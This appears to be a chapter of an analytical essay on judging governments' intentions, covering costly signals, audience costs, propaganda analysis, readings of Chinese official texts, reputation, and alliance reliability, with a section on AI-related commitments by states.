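*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) added two more kinds of cost. A government incurs installment costs in the future whether or not it keeps its word. When the United States builds a nuclear base abroad to show that it would defend an ally, the construction is a sunk cost, while guarding and staffing the base over the following years is an installment cost. A government incurs reducible costs at once but recovers some of them if it does what it said it would. Someone who threatens to move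 out after a quarrel is more believable with bags already packed, because the packing is wasted if they stay. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President John F. Kennedy evacuated the families of American personnel from the Guantánamo base, which did little to help win a war but reduced the harm that one would do to Americans.

Quek tested all four kinds in December 2017 on 1,707 American adults. They read that country X had threatened war unless country Z withdrew from a territory, and that the signal's cost to X was 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. They then rated how likely X was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

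| Kind of cost | When the government pays | Rating at cost 0 | Rating at cost 2 | Rating at cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now, whatever it does later | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | Later, only if it breaks its word | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | Later, whatever it does | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | Now, but it gets the cost back by keeping its word | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

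Ratings are comparable only within a row, because the four versions used different wording and ratings ranged from 3.11 to 4.45 even when the cost was zero. A low cost made the threat more believable only when the cost was reducible. For the other three kinds of cost, people trusted a low-cost threat no more than a free one. This fits Fearon's suggestion that a half-hearted signal can reveal weakness, since a determined government could have sent a stronger one. A threat with a high installment cost was not clearly more believable than a free one, perhaps because people discount future costs.

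Quek measured what people believe, and those beliefs can be wrong. In *Real-effort and Communication*, Bradley (2024) had people make promises that took different amounts of effort. Recipients acted more often on the promises that took more effort, but the people who made those promises were not significantly more trustworthy. When Bradley asked recipients directly, they did not expect these people to be more trustworthy. Effort is not evidence of honesty if dishonest speakers are as willing to make the effort as honest ones.

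### Gorbachev's concessions

The best-known example of a government reassuring its rivals through sacrifices is the end of the Cold War. In his 2005 book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*, Kydd argues that the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev won the West's trust by making concessions that an expansionist government would have been unlikely to make. Gorbachev's earlier gestures had involved smaller sacrifices. In 1985 he stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited Washington to do the same, and American officials dismissed the offer as propaganda. Under a 1987 treaty, however, the Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many medium-range missiles as the United States. In December 1988 Gorbachev announced that he would cut 500,000 troops and withdraw thousands of tanks from Eastern Europe. Soviet troops left Afghanistan in February 1989, and later that year Moscow let the communist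 governments of Eastern Europe fall.

These acts meet the definition of a costly signal fairly well. A government that hoped to dominate Europe would have lost much more by withdrawing those tanks than one that only wanted security. But if Rosato is right that the Soviet Union could no longer afford to compete, a government with expansionist aims might have made the same cuts and waited for better times. This possibility lowers the likelihood ratio, but probably not to 1, because poverty explains a smaller army better than it explains letting allied governments fall without a fight.

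In a passage that Yoder quotes, Kydd concluded from his theory that signals that separate peaceful governments from hostile ones "will always be available". He inferred that if reassurance fails, the natural interpretation is that at least one side had hostile aims. Yoder disagrees, because a peaceful government may find such signals too dangerous to send. The Soviet Union could withdraw from Eastern Europe and still have thousands of nuclear warheads to deter an attack, but few governments have that kind of protection.

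Gorbachev's concessions also revealed only his own government's aims, not those of the Russian leaders in power in 2014 or 2022. But the withdrawal outlasted the intentions behind it, so later leaders had to start from much further east, whatever they wanted.

### Do audiences punish leaders who break their word?

A government can tie its hands only if someone will punish it for going back on its word. In Fearon's account this is usually the domestic public, and the penalty is called an audience cost. Michael Tomz tested the idea in survey experiments, published in 2007, that described a foreign crisis to Americans. Some read that the president had stayed out of it, and others that the president had threatened to use force and then backed down. The second group disapproved more, although the president had not intervened in either version. Many later experiments have found the same pattern.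 But audience costs make a threat believable only if foreigners expect them, and *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary* (2026) points out that people in the threatened country may not.

Historians and historically minded political scientists have been more doubtful. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard argued in 2011 that leaders seldom make threats clear enough to trap themselves, and that the public cares more about whether a policy is good than whether it is consistent. Marc Trachtenberg examined a dozen crises between great powers and, according to Quek, found hardly any in which audience costs had mattered much. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, goes further, arguing that governments deliberately avoid tying their hands so they can stay out of the wrong war.

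The experiments and the histories may both be right. Tomz's respondents judged a president who had already made an explicit threat, but real leaders decide how explicit to be, and if they fear punishment they will leave themselves a way out. A forecaster should therefore look closely at the wording. A specific commitment with no way out is unusual and deserves weight. Vagueness from a leader who could easily have been clear is some evidence of reluctance.

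Leaders also need the means to keep their word. *Statements of Resolve* (McManus, 2017) analysed statements by American presidents and three Cold War conflicts. McManus found that vows not to back down could coerce adversaries, but only if the president had enough military strength and political support at home to follow through. Something similar may apply to promises of restraint. A president who promises not to use a technology needs the support of Congress and the armed forces, and the promise is less credible if they disagree.

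Authoritarian leaders can face audience costs too. Jessica Weeks argued in 2008 that party officials or generals can punish a leader for backing down from a public commitment if they can act together to remove him. A leader they could remove can make commitments about as credible as an elected leader's, but a dictator who controls appointments and the security services cannot. Whether Xi Jinping faces these costs depends partly on whether senior party members could still act against him, which is hard to judge from outside China.

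In two survey experiments published in 2019, Jessica Chen Weiss and Allan Dafoe found that the Chinese public disapproved more of inaction if their government had explicitly threatened to use force. But respondents approved of vague tough talk, even when nothing followed. On this evidence, Beijing loses public approval at home if it doesn't carry out an explicit threat, while vague tough talk may gain it approval and so is weak evidence of its intentions.

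### From threats to assurances

Nearly all of this research concerns threats, and audience costs are probably weaker for assurances. Many voters dislike a leader who backs down from a fight, but they may not mind one who breaks a promise of restraint toward a rival, and some will be pleased. Jack Levy and colleagues reported in 2015 that Americans disapproved of a president who promised to stay out of a conflict and then went in. Makito Takei and Philip Paolino repeated the experiment in 2023 and did not find the effect. Yoder concludes that assurances create weaker audience costs than threats, or none.

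Foreign audiences may be more reliable. In May 2024, 1,515 American adults took part in a survey experiment about a tense relationship between China and Japan in the 2030s. In half the versions China announced a massive military buildup, and in the other half Japan did. Some respondents also learned that the buildup broke the country's earlier commitment to peace or military restraint. All respondents rated how likely they were to believe the country's future commitments, on a scale from 1 to 4.

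Learning about the broken commitment lowered China's rating by 0.40 points and the share of people inclined to believe it by 18 percentage points. Japan's rating fell by only 0.16 points and the share by 5 points, a drop that could have been due to chance. The buildup was the same in every version, so the difference must come from the broken promise. Governments therefore seem to lose credibility abroad when they break a general promise of peace, and rivals lose more than allies. But respondents were about as willing as before to work with either government on other matters. A government that stood to gain enough could reasonably expect to survive that kind of penalty.

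Yoder gives other reasons why results about threats carry over badly:

- A crisis ends in days or weeks, usually with the same leaders in office. An assurance about a rising power or a new technology has to hold for decades, and a leader cannot easily stake a successor's reputation.
- A government that buys weapons to support a threat ends up stronger, while one that gives up weapons to support an assurance ends up weaker, even against countries it had no wish to reassure.
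- In a dispute, a government can make one claim more believable by giving up another. In the 1960s the United States acknowledged that it would back down over Czechoslovakia, which made its commitment to Berlin more convincing. A government that is trying to look harmless has the opposite incentive, to hide which issues it cares about most.

Kydd suggested that leaders could constrain themselves by publicly adopting a pacifist ideology. Yoder objects that this would also constrain them against third parties. Japan after 1945 is perhaps the closest real case, and it could maintain its restraint partly because the United States had promised to defend it.

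Observers can also act to make a rival's conduct more informative. Yoder mentions that a declining power could impose limited containment whatever the rising power does, so that a hostile government gains less by pretending to be friendly. It could instead withdraw from a region and see how the rising power behaves with less to hold it back. Withdrawal is a real test, but the declining power could lose a lot if the rising power turns out to be hostile.

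### What a costly signal about AI would look like

*Decoding Intentions*, an October 2023 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applied Quek's four kinds of cost to AI. Governments were then only beginning to make formal commitments about AI, and the report covered companies as well as states because companies were doing much of the leading work. Its examples are useful, but they vary in how well they show whether a government would use AI to dominate others.

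CSET's examples of tying hands include national policy statements, votes in international bodies and public promises to test AI models. These have the same weaknesses as other assurances. Few voters would punish a president for breaking a promise about AI made to foreigners, and a successor may not be bound by it. Such statements may also harm a government in ways it did not intend. CSET warned that by promoting "democratic AI", meaning AI that respects human rights and privacy, the United States risked alienating partners who did not share those values and being accused of hypocrisy if it fell short of them.

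The paper's examples of sunk costs are licensing rules for algorithms and large investments in testing facilities, and its examples of reducible costs include investments in models that people can interpret. All of these could show that a government takes safety seriously. They are much weaker evidence of its aims abroad, because a government that planned to coerce its neighbours would also want AI that it understood and could control. It might even want such AI more than a government without those plans, since it would be relying on the technology in a conflict.

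The installment costs look more promising. CSET lists long-term verification of AI systems and ways of accounting for how data centres use their AI chips. If foreigners could see those accounts, a government with a secret military project would risk more each year than one without. Such checks may not be technically possible, however, and openness about computing could also expose an honest government's commercial and military secrets. CSET recognised this conflict between transparency and security, which could lead even a restrained government to refuse the checks.

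## The view that official texts reveal aims if read closely

Governments write assurances for foreigners, but most of what they publish is for their own people. Officials need to know what to work towards, and the public usually needs some preparation before it has to fight or pay for a war. A government that filled all these texts with lies would confuse the people it relies on. Analysts who read official texts closely therefore think that even propaganda is informative. It may reveal a plan, because a government has to start preparing people before it acts. It may also constrain later policy, because a government will find it awkward to abandon what it has taught its citizens.

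The newsletter Pekingnology argues that China's official language constrains its government. Beijing teaches "peaceful development" and the rejection of hegemony in schools, on the evening news and in party training, so visibly contradicting these ideas would hurt the government politically. That is probably true, but the damage may be small if the government can describe a war as defensive. *China's Forbearance Has Limits* (Godwin and Miller, 2013), a study for the US National Defense University, reports that China called both its 1962 attack on India and its 1979 invasion of Vietnam defensive counterattacks. People who have learned that their country never bullies anyone may conclude that the other side started the war. There is better evidence that propaganda reveals a government's plans, much of it from the Second World War.

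### How Allied analysts read Nazi propaganda

In February 1941 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulated domestic radio, received money to monitor foreign broadcasts. A CIA history traces the idea partly to Breckinridge Long, an assistant secretary of state, who feared that war would close American embassies and end their reporting. The FCC's analysts studied German radio and newspapers and tried to work out what Nazi leaders were planning.

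Some early analysts hoped to find one regular pattern, such as a type of campaign that always came before an attack. *Prediction of Political Action by Means of Propaganda Analysis* (1956), by Alexander George, a political scientist at the RAND Corporation, described the less direct method that replaced this search. The analyst infers from the words what the propagandists were trying to achieve, and from that, what the leaders must have expected or planned. At each step the analyst imagines a different plan and asks whether the propaganda would have changed, which amounts to estimating a likelihood ratio without the numbers.

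How much official texts reveal about a planned action depends on the kind of action. George distinguished actions that would shock a government's own public, such as using a weapon the public thought immoral, from welcome ones, such as a victory or bigger food rations, and from those the leaders themselves doubted would succeed. A government has good reason to prepare people for a shock, less reason to announce a pleasant surprise, and strong reason to keep quiet about an action it doubts will succeed.

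British analysts used this kind of reasoning in 1943, when German propaganda was promising retaliation for the bombing of German cities. They assumed that Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, would not deliberately mislead Germans about an increase in German power, and concluded that Germany had some sort of new weapon. They also estimated its timing by assuming that Goebbels would allow himself at most three months of such propaganda, since he would not want to raise hopes too long before he could satisfy them.

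The weapon was the V-1 flying bomb, which first hit London in June 1944. George reports that it took so long to appear that some senior Allied officers thought the launching sites in northern France were a hoax to draw bombers away from real targets. Propaganda analysts inferred that the weapon had been delayed, and Goebbels's diary partly supports their inference. In September 1943 Hitler told him that British air raids had delayed preparations by four to eight weeks.

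The inference worked because a false promise would have hurt Goebbels's standing with an audience he needed. It would have been less reliable in 1945, when Nazi leaders were still promising miracle weapons but had little left to lose.

### George's check against German records

After the war, George compared the FCC's inferences with captured German documents and the diaries of German officials. One inference from early 1943 concerned whether Germany would launch another great summer offensive against the Soviet Union. In late May an American general returned from conferences in Washington believing that Germany was about to attack on a "monstrous" scale. German orders from March mentioned only taking the initiative in certain sectors, and Goebbels wrote in May of a limited offensive towards Kursk. George counted this as support for analysts who had not expected an offensive like those of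 the previous two summers. The word "limited" understates the scale of Kursk, which became one of the largest battles of the war, but the front was much narrower than in 1941 or 1942.

Two other cases show how much the quality of the evidence varied. Japan had executed captured American airmen, and the German press reported the Japanese threats. Goebbels's diary confirms that Hitler did not intend to copy them. The FCC had also noticed a change in German broadcasts to Brazil in 1942. Hitler authorised a submarine attack in Brazilian waters that May, and German submarines sank several Brazilian ships in August. But George found no document linking the broadcasts to the attack, so the two may have been unconnected.

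George published the full results in a 1959 book, *Propaganda Analysis*, which included 20 case studies. He could score only inferences that were specific enough and for which records had survived, and most of those proved accurate. This is impressive, but the success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often a well-informed person would have been right without reading the propaganda. The Russian case is stronger evidence than the overall rate because other Allied officials looked at the same question and got it wrong.

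Failures of propaganda analysis show that a close reader can miss evidence by asking the wrong question. According to the CIA's review, *Propaganda Analysis, by Alexander L. George*, American analysts missed German concern about North Africa in 1942, where the Allies landed that November. Nobody had told them to look for it, so they kept searching for signs of what the Nazis expected across the English Channel or in northern Europe. The Americans also did less well than the British on the V-weapons. George recognised that leaders may decide not to prepare the public for an action, for instance to preserve surprise. Even then, he thought, analysts could help by working out the action's aims once it had begun. He concluded cautiously that propaganda analysis could support certain kinds of inference and that its techniques could improve.

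American intelligence kept up the practice. The CIA's *Research and Propaganda Analysis Methodology* (1988) records that one analyst had just spent more than two years studying the history and methods of propaganda analysis. By then, China had become one of the field's main subjects.

### Ranking Chinese warnings

Chinese officials and newspapers make far more hostile statements than China acts on. Godwin and Miller proposed a way to identify the statements that matter from who makes them and their exact wording.

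| Authority | Leader speaking | Official protest | Item in the People's Daily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | Party general secretary, president or premier | Government statement | Editorial |
| High | Politburo member or vice premier | Foreign Ministry statement | Commentator article |
| Lower | Head of a Central Committee department, or minister | Statement by a ministry spokesman | Observer article |
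| Lowest | Provincial party chief or governor | Comment at a press briefing | Other semi-official commentary |

Godwin and Miller treat commentary in the People's Daily, the Communist Party's official newspaper, as the only press commentary that represents the regime's position on a foreign crisis. They rank China's standard warnings roughly by how threatening they are. The mildest is that a country is "playing with fire". Stronger warnings say that China "cannot stand idly by" and that its "forbearance has limits". One of the strongest is that China is "forced to counterattack". The United States has a similar scale, from saying that no option is off the table to saying that there may be no option but force.

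Beijing issued escalating warnings before it fought in Korea in 1950, against India in 1962, against the Soviet Union in 1969 and in Vietnam in 1979. It also issued such warnings to the United States over Vietnam from 1965 and to Taiwan in 1991, but did not use force. Godwin and Miller think deterrence worked in those last two cases. The warnings are conditional, so even the most serious ones don't mean war is coming.

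The absence of a warning may be more informative than a warning. Suppose, with invented numbers, that high-level warnings precede 90% of China's major uses of force but also appear in 5% of periods that stay peaceful. A forecaster who starts with a 5% chance of force should raise it to about 49% after such a warning and lower it to about 0.6% without one. The real figures are unknown, because Godwin and Miller chose crises in which Beijing had used the warnings and did not count quiet periods. They also found that Beijing used the warnings less consistently when it thought the threat was smaller.

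Their cases come from decades when China was weaker than its main rivals and had good reason to try deterrence first. They asked whether Beijing might attack by surprise instead once its forces were stronger, and concluded that it would almost certainly keep issuing warnings. That conclusion applies a record ending in 2004 to a much more powerful China, so it deserves less confidence than their account of the past.

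The ranking is good at filtering out statements that don't represent the government's position. RAND's *The Signal and the Noise* (2021) applied a similar checklist to threats against Australia by Hu Xijin, then editor of the nationalist newspaper Global Times. Government bodies and other official outlets had not repeated the threats, and RAND judged them extremely unlikely to be an authoritative signal.

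Wong (2026), in *Forecasting the use of force*, listed 19 Chinese phrases that threaten unspecified consequences and measured how often they appeared in 1,111 People's Daily articles about Taiwan from 2016 to 2022. A one-percentage-point rise in these phrases' share of the words went with 2.7 times the odds of a military escalation the next day. One point is a very large rise, since the phrases made up only 2.06% of the words in the most threatening article.

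The result counts against the idea that vague Chinese threats are mostly a substitute for action. But Wong took the escalations from a database of news reports and kept only events classed as the use of force. China and Taiwan did not go to war in those years, so these events must have been small incidents, exercises or classification mistakes. Wong claims only that the texts help forecast short-term escalation, and a day's notice of an incident is very different from evidence about what China wants over decades.

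### Predicting policy from the front page

*Reading China* (Chan and Zhong, 2018) introduces the Policy Change Index, a method for predicting policy changes months ahead without requiring the researcher to choose any phrases. The method relies on the Chinese Communist Party's tight control of the People's Daily. The party leader has to approve the most important editorials, and editors who resist risk losing their jobs. In 1957 Mao Zedong removed the editor-in-chief, Deng Tuo, after Deng declined to promote some of his speeches. Mao called him "a dead man running the paper". If the leadership wants officials and citizens to change direction, the newspaper should change too, often before the policy does.

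Chan and Zhong collected about 1.9 million articles, nearly everything the newspaper had printed since 1946. For each quarter, they trained an algorithm on the previous five years of articles to predict whether an article had appeared on the front page, using its text and details such as its length. They then tested it on the new quarter. If it did about as well as before, the editors' priorities had probably stayed the same. If it did much better or worse, something had changed.

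They could not simply count correct guesses. Only 11.8% of the articles were on the front page, so an algorithm that always guessed "not on the front page" would be right 88% of the time and learn nothing. They used a score from 0 to 1, called F1, which is high only if the algorithm finds most of the front-page articles without wrongly including many others. The index is the gap between two scores:

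index = | F1 on held-back articles from the previous five years − F1 on the new quarter |

Suppose the algorithm scores 0.80 on the older articles. A score of 0.78 on the new quarter gives an index of 0.02, which suggests continuity. A score of 0.60 gives 0.20, which suggests a change of policy.

Researchers must then read the articles that the algorithm got wrong to find out what has changed. In early 2004, an unusual number of articles about welfare and support for rural areas reached the front page. The government later slowed its market reforms and launched a set of social policies. In early 1993, by contrast, the front page suddenly became easier to predict. Reformers and conservatives had been competing for influence over it, but now articles in favour of reform were appearing there consistently. That November the government announced a broad programme of market reforms.

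The index also rose before the Great Leap Forward, Mao's disastrous industrial campaign of 1958, and before the economic reforms of 1978. It gave no advance sign of the Cultural Revolution in 1966, which Mao began as a covert operation against his opponents, or of the 2008 stimulus package, a response to an unexpected financial crisis. It did not register the 1989 suppression of the Tiananmen Square protests at all. The newspaper printed one article about the suppression on June 4, barely a hundred characters long.

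Chan and Zhong already knew what had happened in nearly all these cases, so the successes are weaker evidence than real forecasts would be. They made one real forecast in early 2019, when they read the index as a sign that China would not make major concessions in its trade talks with the United States. Zhong (2024) reports in *How the Policy Change Index Can Help Us Understand China's Next Moves* that the talks broke down two weeks later. But the two governments signed a limited deal the following January, and one forecast cannot establish much either way.

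The index predicted policies well when they needed the cooperation of millions of people, and badly when a few leaders acted in secret or in a hurry. A government that planned to use a powerful technology against its rivals might need only a laboratory, a military command and a small political leadership, so it would have much less reason to prepare the public than Mao had before the Great Leap Forward. The method also depends on an official newspaper, and Chan and Zhong say an index based on American newspapers would not predict American policy.

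### What Does China Want?

The studies of warnings and front pages try to predict particular actions. Reading a government's long-term aims is much harder. Kang and colleagues tried to do this for China in the journal *International Security*. They wanted to challenge what they called the conventional wisdom in Washington, that China seeks to replace the United States and expand its territory.

The study drew on Xi's speeches (over 300, by the Sinica Podcast's count), the People's Daily and the party's theory journal, *Qiushi*. It traced three expressions. American analysts often quote two of them, "struggle" and "the rise of the East and decline of the West", as signs of hostility or ambition, but usually ignore the third, the assurance that China has "no intention to replace the United States". Software helped to find the expressions and show how their use had changed over time.

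They concluded that China is a status quo power, meaning one that broadly accepts the existing international order, and that its leaders worry more about staying in power at home than about expanding abroad. They described its aims in three ways:

- **Unambiguous.** China cares about its borders, its sovereignty and its foreign trade.
- **Enduring.** Almost every major issue that it cares about goes back at least to the Qing dynasty in the nineteenth century, and Xi created none of its "core interests".
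- **Limited.** Its claims have stayed the same or moved towards settlement while its economy grew from $1.2 trillion in 2000 to $17 trillion in 2023.

*What China Doesn't Want* (2025) repeats for a wider readership the argument that a hostile American military posture in the Pacific is unwise.

The study describes China's aims as "limited", but it counts Taiwan among the places that the region agrees are Chinese, so a war to take Taiwan would be consistent with that description. That would hardly reassure someone who lives in Taiwan or an American planner who might have to defend it. The study is mainly evidence about what China would do beyond Taiwan and its other existing claims.

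In the summer of 2026 the journal printed four letters in response and the authors' reply in *Correspondence* (Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues, 2026). Andrea Ghiselli and Todd Hall objected to relying on how often expressions appear. Beijing usually criticises the United States through euphemisms that readers understand, such as "certain countries", so a search for "the United States" misses much of the criticism. This is a serious problem because the error always makes China look less preoccupied with the United States than it is.

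Ghiselli and Hall also wrote that, even if China's goals have not changed, it has become more willing to take risks as its power has grown. They pointed to clashes with its neighbours, which they thought the article had neglected. A forecaster should take this point seriously whatever the texts contain, because a country can become far more dangerous without adding to its long-standing claims once it has the means to enforce them.

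Gruffydd-Jones (2026), in *Correspondence*, welcomed the challenge to the consensus but objected that the data show only what China says it wants. The article had conceded that nobody can know whether the stated goals are empty rhetoric, but argued that they are at least what China wants its own people to believe. Gruffydd-Jones replied, correctly, that leaders may not believe what they want their people to believe. Domestic propaganda is still better evidence than a speech to foreigners when the government needs its people to act on it, as Goebbels needed Germans to keep working through the bombing. It is less clear that Beijing needs schoolchildren to act on what it tells them about hegemony.

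Arash Heydarian Pashakhanlou of the Swedish Defence University wrote another of the letters. Rush Doshi wrote the last one, and his own work shows how much two readings of party texts can differ.

### Doshi's opposite reading

Doshi's book *The Long Game* came out in 2021, the year he joined the Biden administration to work on China policy. He too relied heavily on party texts, including leaders' speeches, collected works and memoirs, but concluded that China has long been trying to displace the United States as the world's leading power. He paid more attention to what leaders told senior officials about strategy than to how often a phrase appears.

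In Doshi's account, Chinese leaders came to see the United States as their main threat after the Tiananmen protests, the Gulf War and the collapse of the Soviet Union. They told officials to hide China's capabilities and bide their time. After the 2008 financial crisis, President Hu Jintao told Chinese diplomats to "actively accomplish something", and after 2016 Xi's language became more global. Doshi then checked whether China's conduct had changed at the same points. Until 2008, the navy concentrated on submarines, mines and missiles, which could keep American ships away. It then put more effort into aircraft carriers, which could operate farther from home.

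Doshi's approach allows that the party may write differently for different readers. SCSP, an American think tank, likewise holds that the party had long seen the United States as an adversary but played this down in propaganda for foreigners while biding its time. *Politics by Numbers* (2022), from the Daniel K. Inouye Asia-Pacific Center for Security Studies, measured the tone of Chinese statements and found that the gap between how Xi discussed Taiwan at home and abroad was the widest on record. Such gaps matter to a forecaster because a government would not need two versions if it were happy for everyone to read the same one. However, the material Doshi used was also public or had become public. Wong notes that scholars on all sides have to rely on such material because China's private diplomatic records are closed.

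### Would the texts look different if the other side were right?

Kang, Wong and Chan emphasize that Chinese texts rarely mention ambitions for global leadership or hegemony, but the texts would probably rarely mention them even if Doshi were right. A reader made this objection in a comment on Pekingnology. The reader agreed that analysts should not ignore China's peaceful statements, but thought the study took them too much at face value, and pointed out that imperial Japan had promised Asia a "co-prosperity sphere" to counter Western imperialism. Aggressive aims are sometimes stated openly, as when Hitler called for conquest in the east in *Mein Kampf*, but he wrote it before he held power, and in office he gave many assurances of peace. The rarity of hegemonic language is therefore only weak evidence against Doshi's view.

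The finding that China's territorial claims have not grown is stronger evidence of limited aims. A government that wanted new territory would eventually have to tell its mapmakers, coast guard and teachers, so new claims would probably appear in official texts. Suppose the chance of finding no new claims is 90% if China's aims are limited and 60% if they are expansive. The likelihood ratio would be 1.5, enough to raise a forecast of limited aims from 60% to 69%. The increase is modest because a state can dominate others without annexing them. The United States became the leading power in the Pacific largely through alliances, bases and trade, and China could seek the same position without making new territorial claims.

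Some of Doshi's evidence has the same weakness. A China that only wanted to be left alone would also have told its officials in the 1990s to keep a low profile, and bought mines and submarines to keep American ships at a distance. The later change is stronger evidence. If China had acted only out of fear, it should have relaxed as the United States seemed to weaken. Doshi finds that it became more ambitious instead, which is what we would expect if American strength had been holding it back. Even so, a richer country with more trade to protect might want aircraft carriers for defensive reasons.

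Both readings also leave the scholar much choice. Doshi picked a few turning points from a huge body of documents, knowing what China had done afterwards, while Kang, Wong and Chan picked three expressions. Translation adds another choice. In 2020 the US State Department published a paper that based its conclusions about China's long-term aims partly on a disputed translation of one of Xi's speeches. Close reading would be more convincing if the two camps agreed in advance which texts to read and what each side expected to find.

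Such a test is possible for Taiwan, at least. A commentary in War on the Rocks argued that the best evidence of a coming attack would be signs that Beijing had put unification above its other goals, and that such signs were conspicuously lacking. A search could have found them if they existed, since the party would find it hard to change its priorities without telling the officials who carry them out. But it could probably limit knowledge of an attack's date to a much smaller group.

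## The view that record and incentives predict better than words

Doshi read the party's texts and then checked them against what the Chinese navy was buying. Analysts who hold the fourth view would have started with the navy's purchases. They predict what a government will do from its past behavior, what it now stands to gain and has the power to take, and what its institutions allow its leaders to do. They treat its assurances as mostly redundant, because a government with good reason to hold back will usually do so without a promise, and a promise is unlikely to stop it once that reason has gone.

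These kinds of evidence can point in different directions, so preferring actions to words isn't enough to settle a forecast. A country might have given way in every border dispute for thirty years and have just doubled the size of its army. Its record suggests restraint, but its new power gives it a reason to behave differently. If its parliament has to approve any war, the forecast also depends on who its members are.

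### Does a record matter?

Daryl Press, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, thinks a country's record matters much less than leaders suppose. In *The Credibility of Power* (2004), he studied how German leaders judged British and French threats in the crises of the 1930s. Britain and France gave way repeatedly, so if retreating ruined a country's credibility, German leaders should have believed each new threat less than the one before. Press found that they looked at the military balance instead, believing the threats while it favoured the Allies and dismissing them once it favoured Germany. In his later book, *Calculating Credibility*, he noted the oddity that leaders take care to keep their own commitments but pay little attention to whether their adversaries keep theirs (quoted in The American Conservative's *The Politics of "Credibility"*).

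Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2015), in *Revisiting Reputation*, replied that Press was wrong to treat interests as an alternative to the record. Outsiders cannot observe how much a government cares about something, so they infer it partly from what the government did in the past. Officials may later remark that a country has little interest in its colonies without mentioning the earlier crises from which they inferred this. A historian who searches the minutes of the next crisis will then find few references to past behaviour, even though it informed the officials' view.

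Their example is Argentina's 1982 invasion of the Falkland Islands, a British territory. Before the invasion, the Argentine foreign minister reasoned that Britain had negotiated rather than fought over its colonies since the Suez crisis of 1956, most recently in Rhodesia. Once the crisis began, Argentine representatives said only that Britain did not value the islands enough to fight.

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo also tested the idea on 2,332 militarised disputes between 1816 and 2001. A country that had given way without using force in the previous year was more than twice as likely to face a new challenge as one that had not done so for ten years, after allowing for each country's number of disputes and both sides' military strength. Even countries that had played no part in the earlier dispute were about 60% more likely to challenge the country that had given way. Giving way over territory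 made a new territorial challenge more than fifteen times as likely, while giving way over other matters had a far smaller effect that could have been due to chance. A country that had given way remained more likely to be challenged even after its leader changed.

A critic of their argument, writing in War on the Rocks, accepted that a state's past behaviour probably influences its potential adversaries, but denied that the United States must therefore intervene in one country to coerce another. The finding about territory partly supports the critic, because a record seems to count mainly in similar disputes.

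Both sides of this debate study what governments believe about each other, but a forecaster also needs to know whether those beliefs are right. In the two leading examples, they were wrong. German leaders discounted Allied threats in 1939 because the military balance had shifted, but Britain and France declared war. The Argentine junta discounted Britain's commitment to the Falklands because of Britain's record, but Britain sent a fleet. The junta's forecast failed even though the record was accurate, perhaps because Britain cared more about the Falklands than about Rhodesia, or because the junta overlooked how an invasion would change what the British public would accept.

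### What governments pay attention to

The Berlin crisis of 1958 to 1963 is an unusually well-documented case of one government weighing another's words and deeds. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, twice demanded that the Western powers leave West Berlin, which lay deep inside communist East Germany. For *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals*, Katagiri and Min (2018) gathered more than 18,000 American documents from the period, including diplomatic cables reporting Soviet officials' private statements, translations of Soviet public statements, and White House papers. They classified about 1,900 passages by hand according to whether each expressed a Soviet willingness to use force, and trained an algorithm to classify the rest. They also used newspaper reports to list 91 hostile acts, most of them cases in which communist forces stopped or detained Western convoys.

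One additional hostile act eventually raised the number of White House papers expressing concern about Soviet resolve by 12% to 15% of its weekly average. A private threat from a senior Soviet official raised it by 5% to 8%, and a public one by 2% to 3%, which was too little to distinguish from no effect.

The weak effect of public threats is hard to reconcile with the theory that leaders tie their hands by speaking publicly. Katagiri and Min argue that public statements are so numerous, and address so many audiences at once, that officials struggle to tell which ones are meant for them. In their example from the 1973 war in the Middle East, the Nixon administration put American forces on worldwide alert to impress Moscow, but many Soviet leaders concluded that the president was trying to distract Americans from the Watergate scandal.

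The White House may have been right to discount Khrushchev's public threats, since he let his first six-month ultimatum lapse. But the study measures how much attention officials paid to signals, not how accurately those signals predicted behavior. When soldiers stop a convoy, officials have to write memos about it even if they think it reveals little, so hostile acts may have drawn attention partly because they created work. The study also covers threats rather than assurances. Nobody has shown that a private assurance deserves more weight than a public one, and a government can deceive a rival in private too.

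Leaders and their intelligence agencies also tend to use different evidence to judge an adversary's intentions. In *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013) and *Knowing the Adversary* (2014), Yarhi-Milo used 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to examine how Britain assessed Nazi Germany before the Second World War and how the Carter and Reagan administrations assessed the Soviet Union. Leaders relied heavily on vivid information, above all their impressions from meeting their counterparts, and sometimes ignored costly signals that theorists would expect them to notice. Intelligence analysts concentrated on military capabilities. Yarhi-Milo calls this selective attention, and found only mixed support for the rival theories that observers infer intentions mainly from costly behaviour or mainly from capabilities.

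Personal impressions are an unreliable guide to intentions. After meeting Hitler in September 1938, the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, wrote that he seemed "a man who could be relied upon when he had given his word". Six months later Hitler broke his word and occupied Prague. But Reagan's meetings with Gorbachev helped persuade him that Soviet policy was changing, and Gorbachev's later concessions suggest he was right. Analysts who count missiles instead are likely to notice a change of intentions late, because capabilities change slowly.

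An adviser's profession also matters when weighing their advice. Casler (2021) analysed American national security documents and decisions from the early Cold War, and argues that military officials equated credibility with military strength while diplomats equated it with a reputation for reliability and resolve. Press's theory therefore resembles the military officials' view, and the reply to it resembles the diplomats'. A forecaster who reads that "officials believe" a rival will keep its word would benefit from finding out whether those officials are military officials or diplomats.

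### How often states keep their alliance promises

Alliances provide a large body of evidence about whether governments keep their promises, because historians can check whether an ally fought when war came. Published estimates of how often allies keep these promises vary widely. *Measuring alliance reliability* (Storm 2023), a study for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, compares them.

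| Study | Period | What it counted | Promises kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabrosky | 1816–1965 | Whether allies joined the war | 27% |
| Leeds, Long and Mitchell | 1816–1944 | Whether allies did what the treaty required | 74.5% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann | 1816–2003 | The same, with later wars added | 50% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann | 1816–2003 | Defence pacts only | 41% |

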